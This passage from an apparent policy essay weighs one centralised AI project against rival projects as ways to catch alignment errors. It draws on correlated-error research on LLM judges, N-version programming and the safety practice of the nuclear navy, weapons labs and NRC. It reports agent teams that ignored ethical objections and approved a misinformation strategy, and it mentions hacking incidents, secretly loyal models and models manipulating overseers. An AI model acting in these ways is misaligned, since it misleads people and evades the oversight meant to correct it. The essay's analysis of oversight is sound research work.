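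MacAskill worries that such a project would be slow and bureaucratic, and that incompetence could itself lead to an AI takeover. His other main hesitations are that the arrangement would be very unusual and could concentrate power.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would be bad overall, though they are very unsure. Their main reason is that it would concentrate power and make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. They doubt it would much reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up and regulation could limit racing between separate companies.

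So their verdict is only partly about error correction, and someone could accept that a single project would catch more of its own mistakes and still oppose it on their other grounds. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group could secretly train a model to serve the group's interests, and that a single project would have fewer independent experts to expose this. This worry bears on error correction because finding a deliberately planted loyalty would take much the same skills and access as finding an ordinary alignment error.

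They also explain what would change their minds. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many people who worry about it, and someone with a higher estimate might care more about gaining time than about spreading power. They would also reconsider if regulation proved unable to restrain Western companies. That possibility has become harder to dismiss since their paper came out in December 2024, because several of those companies' leaders have said publicly that the industry needs to slow down.

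They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and they suggest some mixtures of the two. Separate companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Or one project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. A mistake in that project's basic training would reach every product, but many outside companies would be working closely with its models and would hear from customers when something went wrong.

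## Would several projects make different mistakes?

Separate AI projects can catch one another's errors only if they don't all overlook the same things. The case for merging them also depends on independence, because extra projects add chances of disaster only if they can fail separately. Real projects are only partly independent, and evidence from software engineering, the philosophy of science and recent tests of AI models helps show where their mistakes overlap.

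### What a shared cause does to a second opinion

Suppose two reviewers check a model and each misses 10 percent of its faults. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of the faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose 30 percent of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as an error in a textbook they both studied. Then both miss the same 3 percent of the faults for that reason. Each misses another 7 percent for unrelated reasons, and these misses overlap on about 0.5 percent of the faults. In total, about 3.5 percent of the faults get past both reviewers.

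A third reviewer with the same textbook would lower the figure only to about 3.04 percent, and adding more such reviewers could never bring it below 3 percent. If the misses were independent, the third reviewer would cut the figure from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula. If two reviewers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of faults they both miss is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same faults. In the textbook example it is about 0.28.

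The formula can support consolidation, because in the example, halving each reviewer's miss rate reduces joint misses more than halving the correlation does. The first lowers them from 3.5 percent to about 1.6, and the second to about 2.3. If a merged project halved its reviewers' miss rates, their correlation could double and joint misses would still fall slightly, to 2.9 percent. But the reviewers would have to miss half as many of the faults that matter, not just do better on average.

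Shared causes also weaken the claim that more projects mean more chances of disaster. In the earlier example, five projects with independent 5 percent risks had a 23 percent chance of at least one disaster. If 30 percent of each project's risk has a common cause, that chance falls by about a fifth, to about 18 percent. The same degree of sharing more than triples the share of errors that two reviewers both miss. Moderate correlation therefore weakens the case for rivals as safety checks more than it weakens the case for having fewer projects.

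### The experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers once hoped to make programs extremely reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. This method, N-version programming, assumes that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

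Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested version.

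The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

A difficult problem can lead people who have never met to make the same mistake. The students had not copied from each other, and a preliminary analysis found that every common fault involved programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

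Algirdas Avizienis, the method's leading advocate, and his former students blamed the result on careless procedures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that a NASA-led group tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It also reports that a single program failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while a vote among three failed 40 times. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer, a worthwhile gain, but independence would have made them roughly 40 times rarer still.

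The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't confirm that failures are independent when those failures are extremely rare. The same problem applies to AI projects. Nobody can wait for enough catastrophic alignment errors to count how often they coincide, so any estimate has to come from smaller mistakes.

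### How should researchers divide their effort?

If everyone follows the most promising approach and it fails, everyone fails. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should spread its effort. He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to discover the structure of an important molecule. Each chemist sensibly chooses the method more likely to work, so nobody tries the other one, which would have succeeded.

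In one of his models, *n* people working on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's maximum chance of success and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches that maximum as more people work on it. Suppose there are 100 chemists and two methods, at most one of which can work. *k* is 0.05 for both methods, and *p* is 60 percent for the better one and 30 percent for the worse one. If all the chemists use the better method, the community has about a 60 percent chance of success. If 57 use it and 43 use the other, the chance is 83 percent.

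Kitcher's selfish chemists do nearly as well as the ideal. They want a prize, and each has a better chance of winning it by working on a less crowded method. With these numbers, about 72 settle on one method and 28 on the other, which gives the community an 81 percent chance of success. Competing AI companies might try different approaches for similar reasons, but only if the market rewards finding a different route to alignment, and it mostly rewards capable products.

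The director of a single project could in principle do better than the prize-seekers by assigning people to methods directly. Kitcher calls such a director a philosopher-monarch, and assumes the monarch has "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories. A real director could misjudge those merits. If the director wrongly thought the second method hopeless, everyone would be put on the first, with no competitor to disagree.

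But competing researchers can also get stuck on one method. Some alternatives achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them, so nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher noted that a laboratory head can solve this by moving a whole group at once. An unfashionable approach to alignment that needs a lot of computing power may face the same problem, and a large project could have the resources to test it properly.

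### When should researchers stop listening to one another?

Even people who start with different views may abandon them too quickly. Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it then takes longer to reach a conclusion.

In rough outline, his model has doctors choose between an old drug that works 50 percent of the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round they use the drug they think is better and share the results with their neighbours. If everyone hears everything, a run of unlucky results can turn all of them against the new drug. Nobody then uses it, so nobody discovers the mistake. If the doctors sit in a ring and each hears only from the two on either side, the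 effect of unlucky results spreads slowly, and someone may keep trying the new drug long enough to show that it is better.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with many other settings and found that the benefit of isolation usually disappears. It remains only when there are few researchers, little data and theories that are hard to tell apart. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it is gone. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group reaches the right answer 99.12 percent of the time in about 20 rounds, while the ring always reaches it but takes 1,977 rounds.

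Alignment research may meet those conditions, since it is a small field whose evidence is often ambiguous. But projects should still share their results. Anthropic found its 2026 hacking incidents because OpenAI had announced its own. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than silence, including agreed standards for how much evidence should settle a question and stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular theory. In all the models they discuss, a community needs a period of disagreement before it settles on an answer. A single project could fund such a period, but it would have to protect the stubborn researchers' budget after most of their colleagues had lost interest.

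People who defend variety often cite the stronger claim that a diverse group beats a group of the best individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem to this effect in 2004. In their model, each problem-solver improves a solution until stuck, then hands it to the next. Under certain assumptions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of the best ones.

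The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has almost no content. Its assumptions guarantee that some type of solver can improve any solution that isn't the best possible. A large random group contains every type, so it never stays stuck. The group of "best" solvers ends up as copies of one solver, who all get stuck in the same place. Thompson is right that this doesn't show diversity to be better than ability in general, so the theorem is little help in deciding whether a project should hire a variety of researchers over excellent ones. But it describes fairly well what happens when a project checks its work with many copies of its best AI model.

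### How varied is alignment research?

The leading companies' methods share an origin. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind jointly published an influential method for training models on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. All three companies later built on this work.

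The projects also share people and suppliers. Researchers move between OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have relied on Irregular's test environments and METR's assessments. Some mistakes recur without a shared supplier. For example, Anthropic and Google each accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to rewards during training. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for alignment problems in 2025, Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3.

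Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on three subjects that they didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study. These were how groups of AI systems behave together, deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, and safety by design, which means building AI whose structure guarantees some kinds of safe behaviour. The field moves fast, so the count is now old, and Anthropic researchers have since worked on groups of AI agents. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and two papers on different subjects can still depend on the same mistaken assumption.

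However, rivals with the same fault can still help each other. Whether they can depends mostly on whether they overlook it at the same time. OpenAI's disclosure was useful to Anthropic because the two companies had made such similar errors in their hacking tests. To use invented numbers, if two companies each have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing a shared fault within a month, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.6²). If they rely on the same flawed monitor, that chance may stay close to 40 percent.

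More organisations don't guarantee independent ways of noticing errors. If AI companies all bought their tests from one supplier and hired the same evaluators, they could make the same mistakes as each other, as American intelligence agencies did over Iraq.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, so the models' errors need to differ too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs.

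*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. All nine models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Meta Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers knew the right answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

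Adding more judges doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula for the number of independent votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). This gives 2.2 for the nine models, and adding similar judges could never raise it above 2.6.

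All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 percent of the time, but unanimous independent judges would almost always have been right. These figures could be better on clearer questions, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and counted the majority's answer as right. But the number of effective votes was also about two when the models compared pairs of answers, a task on which the panel was right 93 percent of the time.

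Averages over pairs of models can also hide the worst case, in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no method of voting or choosing among models can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. Across 67 models, such questions were almost absent from multiple-choice tests but did occur in mathematics and coding tasks that were open-ended, as reviewing a safety argument is. On those tasks, every model failed 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted.

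Using a checker from a different company may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same factual claims, using 15 models with public weights, and read the verdicts both from the models' answers and from their internal activity. In one set of internal readings, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered much more than whether the models came from one family or two.

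The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check cannot catch cases where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

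All these studies measured factual or logical mistakes, mostly in models that are no longer the best. A model can get a date wrong without having a bad aim, and two models trained by rival companies may acquire different aims even if they make the same factual mistakes. The results are better evidence about AI reviewers than about aims. They suggest that a second company's model is a useful but weak additional check, so an industry that relied on such models would lose less by merging than it might expect.

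### When AI does the alignment research

AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, and many plans for aligning more powerful systems depend on it doing much more. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that relying on AI in this way could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

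Some research tasks have no clear marking scheme, and human judgement on them is often wrong. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes people notice and keep the ones people miss.

Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors in a body of work, and reviewers would notice 90 of them. Training might cut the noticeable errors from 90 to 5 and leave the other 10 unchanged. The work would then contain only 15 errors, but reviewers would miss two-thirds of them, up from a tenth. A project that judged its reviewers by their record on the earlier work would trust them far too much.

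Bowkis and colleagues are equally worried about combining results. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe. Together the papers look like a very strong case if they are independent, but they can all be wrong at once if they depend on the same theory of how models behave. AI agents would make this worse, because agents with the same weights and training may share assumptions that nobody has written down, and they could produce far more papers than people could carefully read. Existing proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI mostly break a hard question into easier ones, and they don't yet have a good way to combine correlated answers.

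This is an argument and not a measurement. Human researchers also share assumptions and write for the approval of their reviewers.

An experiment run mostly by Anthropic researchers illustrates what can go wrong inside an automated organisation. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The most profitable solution to each task conflicted with ethical behaviour. For example, one software team had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and the false articles were more popular.

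With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published rules for Claude's behaviour less closely. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the gap, but in the ten consultancy tasks about 78 percent of it remained when the researchers left out refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also saw a gap.

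The transcripts show how this happened. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the ethical constraints dropped out. In the consultancy, when agents raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced system itself, but it approved the strategy without objecting.

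With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy tasks and a hospital task, but it stayed the same size in the news task. The GPT models tested mostly showed no gap. Better models may therefore solve much of this problem, but developers would have to test whole organisations of agents to find out, because testing a single agent would not reveal the gap.

A single project that used one model family to do its research, review that research and monitor the result would be the extreme case of correlated error, because a fault in the family could affect the research, the review and the monitoring at once. If nine copies of a model had an error correlation of 0.9, an invented but plausible figure, they would count as 1.1 independent votes under Kohli's formula.

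A single project could train more than one model family, and if it formed through a merger of several companies, it would inherit several. Keeping them would use up some of the computing power that the merger was supposed to save, so a director under pressure to produce the strongest possible model would be tempted to drop all but one. Competing companies maintain several families without anyone having to decide to, but each company may still check its work mainly with its own models.

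### Separate projects or separate teams?

Whether a rival adds an independent check depends on how its approach differs and how much of the other project's work it can see. A company adds little if it trains its models in a similar way, buys its tests from the same supplier and sees only its competitor's public releases. A team inside a single project could have full access to the model, use different methods and be assigned to prove its colleagues wrong.

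| What two groups might share | Rival projects today | Separate teams in one project |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Much in common, through shared history | Different only if the director pays for it |
| AI models used as reviewers | Different families, with related errors | One family unless the project keeps more |
| Test suppliers | Sometimes the same | The project could assign different ones |
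| Access to the model under review | Usually limited to the public version | Potentially complete |
| Leaders who accept or reject a warning | Different | The same |

Separate teams within one project could notice errors as well as rival projects do, or better, but they would be a much poorer substitute for rivals once a warning reaches the project's leaders. If Anthropic's leaders dismiss a problem, OpenAI's leaders may still take it seriously in their own models and say so publicly. When two teams report to the same director, that person can reject both teams' conclusions, even if the teams reached them independently. Rivals are therefore most valuable when a project's leaders hold the mistaken belief and least valuable when the whole field does.

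A project could measure how independent its teams are. Suppose it planted 200 known faults in a set of models and two teams each missed 20 of them. If the teams were independent, they would miss about two of the same faults. If they missed seven of the same faults, they would share about as much error as in the textbook example, and the project could change one team's methods, staff or AI reviewers and repeat the test. Rival companies could run the same test together if they were willing to give each other access. But the people planting the faults could plant only the kinds they had thought of, and they may overlook the same kinds as the teams.

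## Which single-operator programs have corrected their own errors?

Organisations have checked their own dangerous work without an outside competitor before, as a single AI project with separate internal teams would. Only the US Navy operates American nuclear submarines, and the American government designs its nuclear weapons inside one secret program. No US submarine has sunk at sea since 1968, and no American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Scholars have debated since the 1980s whether such records come from good organisation or luck.

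### Two theories about dangerous technology

Todd La Porte, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant because these seemed to have far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. Leaders put safety first, several people checked the same thing, and staff trained constantly. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank.

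The psychologist Karl Weick, who developed the same ideas, emphasised the habit of treating small failures as signs of larger ones. In one of his examples, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The ship diverted its aircraft until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman was commended at a formal ceremony. All four steps of error correction worked, and the ceremony made the next report more likely.

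The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that a technology can't be run safely forever if it is both complex, so that its parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Backups can make things worse by adding complexity. Complex systems also need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and strict drill, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

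Scott Sagan, who later wrote the warning about extra guards, compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a string of near misses, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour La Porte. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

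Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because military units had reasons to hide near misses or explain them away and so learned little from them. These near misses show that an organisation can have a clean safety record while its reporting is failing. They don't settle the argument, since somebody stopped every one and Perrow never said how soon an accident would come. Better evidence of error correction comes from cases where an organisation found its own fault before the fault did harm.

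### How the Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, given to Congress in 2003 when he was responsible for the Navy's submarine safety requirements, describes the likely sequence of events. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were below standard, which suggests the ship had more than 400 bad joints.

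The Navy thinks at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment and the reactor shut down, while ice blocked the air pipes the crew needed to surface. If this is right, inspectors had noticed the fault, but the Navy did not consider a bad sample of joints a reason to keep the submarine in port. A rival would not have helped, because it could not have inspected the joints.

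Within two months the Navy created a program called SUBSAFE. It covers only what is needed to keep seawater out and to recover if some gets in. The people who do the work sign a record of every weld, part and test that matters to those aims, and someone independent reviews it. Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence the Navy cannot certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Auditors then inspect a sample of the work and the records. An official certifies the submarine for sea trials only after confirming that everyone concerned agrees and that any dissent has been discussed and resolved. If a worker later opens a certified pipe, the Navy has to document and certify it again.

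The program divides authority among three offices. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but a separate technical authority controls the safety requirements, and managers must ask it for any waiver. A third office audits both. NASA sent a team to study these methods a few months before it lost Columbia. The team found the program relatively immune to budget pressure and summed up its rule as "no certification, no submarine" (NASA, 2002). The program must therefore show that a submarine is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to show that launching Challenger was unsafe on the night before its launch.

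Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 20 more by 2025, but it has lost only Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. NAVSEA (2025), the Navy command that runs the program, confirms that no certified submarine has been lost. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without SUBSAFE, because submarines built after 1963 were better than those of 1915. Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion.

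The program's own decline in the 1980s is more informative. The Navy ordered a thorough evaluation in 1984 and created an independent audit office the next year. Auditors and a group of senior engineers found that past success had made people complacent, and that standards "were beginning to be seen as goals". The Navy caught the decline without first losing a certified submarine, whereas NASA let its standards on foam slip in the years before it lost Columbia. The Navy's review was urgent partly because NASA had lost Challenger in January 1986.

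SUBSAFE is much weaker against false evidence. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at Bradken, the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines, falsified test results for 32 years. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she did this for more than 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The falsified results affected 30 submarines. A laboratory employee discovered altered test cards in 2017, and the Navy then spent 50,000 engineering hours assessing the risk.

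None of the Navy's checks had exposed the fraud in three decades, because the paperwork looked right. This is the closest example in the Navy's history to an error that conceals itself. An AI project that let a model run or record its own safety tests would be vulnerable to the same failure, and it might not have an employee who could read the original records, as the laboratory did.

### Naval Reactors

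A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the submarines' nuclear power plants. By 2003 its reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 5,400 years without a reactor accident. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger. If the chance of an accident had been as high as 1 in 1,800 per reactor per year, the Navy would have had only a 5 percent chance of reaching that total without one.

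According to NASA (2003), about 40 people in the organisation report directly to the director, and the heads of field offices and main contractors speak to the director privately at least every two weeks. A critical decision needs the agreement of every technical manager whose part it affects. Several groups separately analyse the safety of each design. The main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gain nothing by finishing early.

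Managers at Naval Reactors are supposed to look for disagreement and, if nobody objects to a proposal, to make sure someone examines it critically. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the organisation for its first 34 years, wanted staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they opposed, and to do it in writing, where weak arguments are easier to see. Staff also study other people's accidents. Between 1996 and 2003, more than 5,000 of them attended a seminar on the Challenger accident, based partly on Diane Vaughan's book.

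Naval Reactors had no separate safety office because it wanted every engineer to be responsible for safety. SUBSAFE relies on such an office, so more than one arrangement can work. But NASA's visitors got most of their information from Naval Reactors itself, which also helped check the report. The report is good evidence of what the organisation tries to do, but weaker evidence of how well junior staff can contradict an admiral in practice.

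The Navy has learned from Challenger, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because others were also running complicated, dangerous machines. A single dominant AI project could study those accidents too, but there would be no comparable AI developers whose accidents it could learn from.

### A rival inside a secret program

In 1952, the American government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, as a rival to Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), it did so partly because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. A second laboratory would also try different designs and reduce the risk of groupthink.

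Livermore's first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, which is a risk of trying something different. Its designs began to succeed by 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which produced smaller warheads and safer explosives. *Warhead politics*, a history of the rivalry, describes congressional support for the competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Both would have helped keep the laboratories different.

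Los Alamos also checked Livermore's claims, and showed that Livermore's X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was not feasible. Formal review between the laboratories was less common while the United States still tested nuclear weapons, because an explosion gave a definite result, as Castle Bravo did while causing great harm. The country carried out 1,032 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992.

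Since then, the laboratories have been more like an AI project, which cannot run a conclusive test of alignment. They responded with much more peer review. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves. Both laboratories trust their results more when the results agree, and they work out why when the results differ. The law has required red teams since 2003. Each laboratory's director can ask a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons the director is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and reports privately to that director.

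Keeping the review private seems to matter. In an earlier competition to design a replacement warhead, each laboratory criticised the other's design at a large meeting with government officials who would help choose the winner. The criticism improved both designs, but the National Academies found that the resentment it caused remained. A private review avoids this resentment, but it also makes it easier for the director to ignore the result.

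Outsiders sometimes found errors that both insiders and their usual reviewers had missed. Staff at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, repeatedly overlooked a mathematical error in a safety system. A reviewer from Britain's weapons laboratory, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. This suggests that an AI project should include some reviewers who know the mathematics but not the project's customs.

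The National Academies' committee judged peer review at the two laboratories healthy but was deeply concerned about competition, because there had been no full warhead design contest since 1992. It also reported worries that the laboratories were becoming too similar as staff moved between them and they shared codes. Its central recommendation was that both keep independent design teams with different methods.

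The committee relied heavily on what the laboratories told it and on its members' own experience, and without nuclear tests it could not check how often the reviews were right. The reviews are still the best precedent for competition inside a monopoly. The laboratories noticed errors, reported them and often fixed them, but the Air Force or Navy sometimes declined to make the changes that reviewers recommended. An entirely separate rival would have added little to the technical checking, because the second laboratory already had the expertise and access.

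### What happens to people who formally disagree

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had a formal process for dissent since about 1976. A history compiled by the NRC suggests it created the process because some of its staff had raised technical concerns in public. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position can submit a "differing professional opinion". According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a three-person panel then reviews the case, ideally with members who have relevant expertise and are outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can appeal the outcome. A separate "non-concurrence" procedure lets staff object to a document while the agency is still drafting it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*.

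The process is well designed, but many staff are afraid to use it. An audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that employees feared reprisals. Two decades later, not much had improved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that in a 2015 survey, only 68 percent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 percent had heard of someone receiving a negative reaction in the past year. The same group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15 percent would be willing to use the process to raise a safety concern.

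People who had used the process were even more negative. In 2016 every response to a survey of them reported exclusion from work and missed promotions, according to Utility Dive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, cautions that the figure could come from a single person. None of these surveys measured how often the process caught a real fault. The NRC has kept trying to repair the process, with a formal assessment in 2018 and plans the next year for handling claims of retaliation.

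The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) agrees that the NRC must hear differing views, but says they shouldn't take up a disproportionate share of its resources.

The weak step here is reporting. An independent rival regulator could help by giving dissenters somewhere else to work, but protecting them from managers who hold a grudge could also help. Safety is the NRC's whole purpose, and its staff have civil service jobs, yet about a third of them were not sure they could speak freely. A dissent channel in an AI project whose main purpose was to build something would probably do worse unless the project's leaders visibly rewarded the people who used it, as the officers of the Carl Vinson did.

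### Which conditions carry over to AI?

| What helped | Example | In an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Stable physical laws | Engineers can calculate the pressure on a pipe | No comparable laws predict a model's aims |
| Clear signs of failure | Leaks, failed weapons tests | A self-concealing error may leave none |
| Long experience | 5,400 reactor-years | Little, and new models can behave differently |
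| Evidence required before permission | Signed records for each weld | Possible for data, scoring rules and tests |
| Standards separate from the schedule | The Navy's technical authority | Possible |
| A second team with its own methods | Livermore | Possible, but expensive |
| Protection in law | The weapons laboratories' red teams | Possible if a legislature agrees |

The successful programs relied heavily on the first three conditions, which AI developers mostly lack. Naval Reactors developed 27 plant designs in its first 55 years, each drawing on lessons from the earlier ones. The Navy can also define a sound weld because metallurgists know why welds fail. Nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for a model's aims, so even perfect signed records would show only that staff had followed a procedure that might not work.

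Even so, such records could prevent many ordinary errors. Anthropic and Google both accidentally scored their models' written reasoning. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, someone would have to sign a record showing that the scoring program could not see the reasoning, and anyone who later changed the program would have to get it recertified. Anthropic's freeze on its training environments in April 2026 was an emergency version of such a rule. A permanent version would slow the project down, but a project without competitors could more easily accept the delay.

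Some researchers would demand much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, wrote in 2017 that developers should be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that a system is aligned, and should change the system only in ways that leave them able to explain it. The institute did not think any project then met all its conditions. A colleague quotes the statement in the discussion of Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. This standard calls for something closer to the Navy's understanding of its pipes, and today's methods of training large models are far from meeting it.

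### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse borrowed from several of these programs in designing safeguards for a centralised American project. The most unusual safeguard would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated person, who would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within about an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision.

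Toyota factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line, and airlines train junior crew to challenge a captain. If each of 1,000 technical staff wrongly stopped a run once every ten years, the project would have about two false alarms a week. At an hour each, they would take up only about 1 percent of its time. Sabotage is a bigger worry, so Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the audit or risk team must quickly review the request.

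The project would have to present a safety case to the board before training starts, after the main stage of training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued. The board would consist of civilian technical experts and be modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, the AI board could refuse to let work continue.

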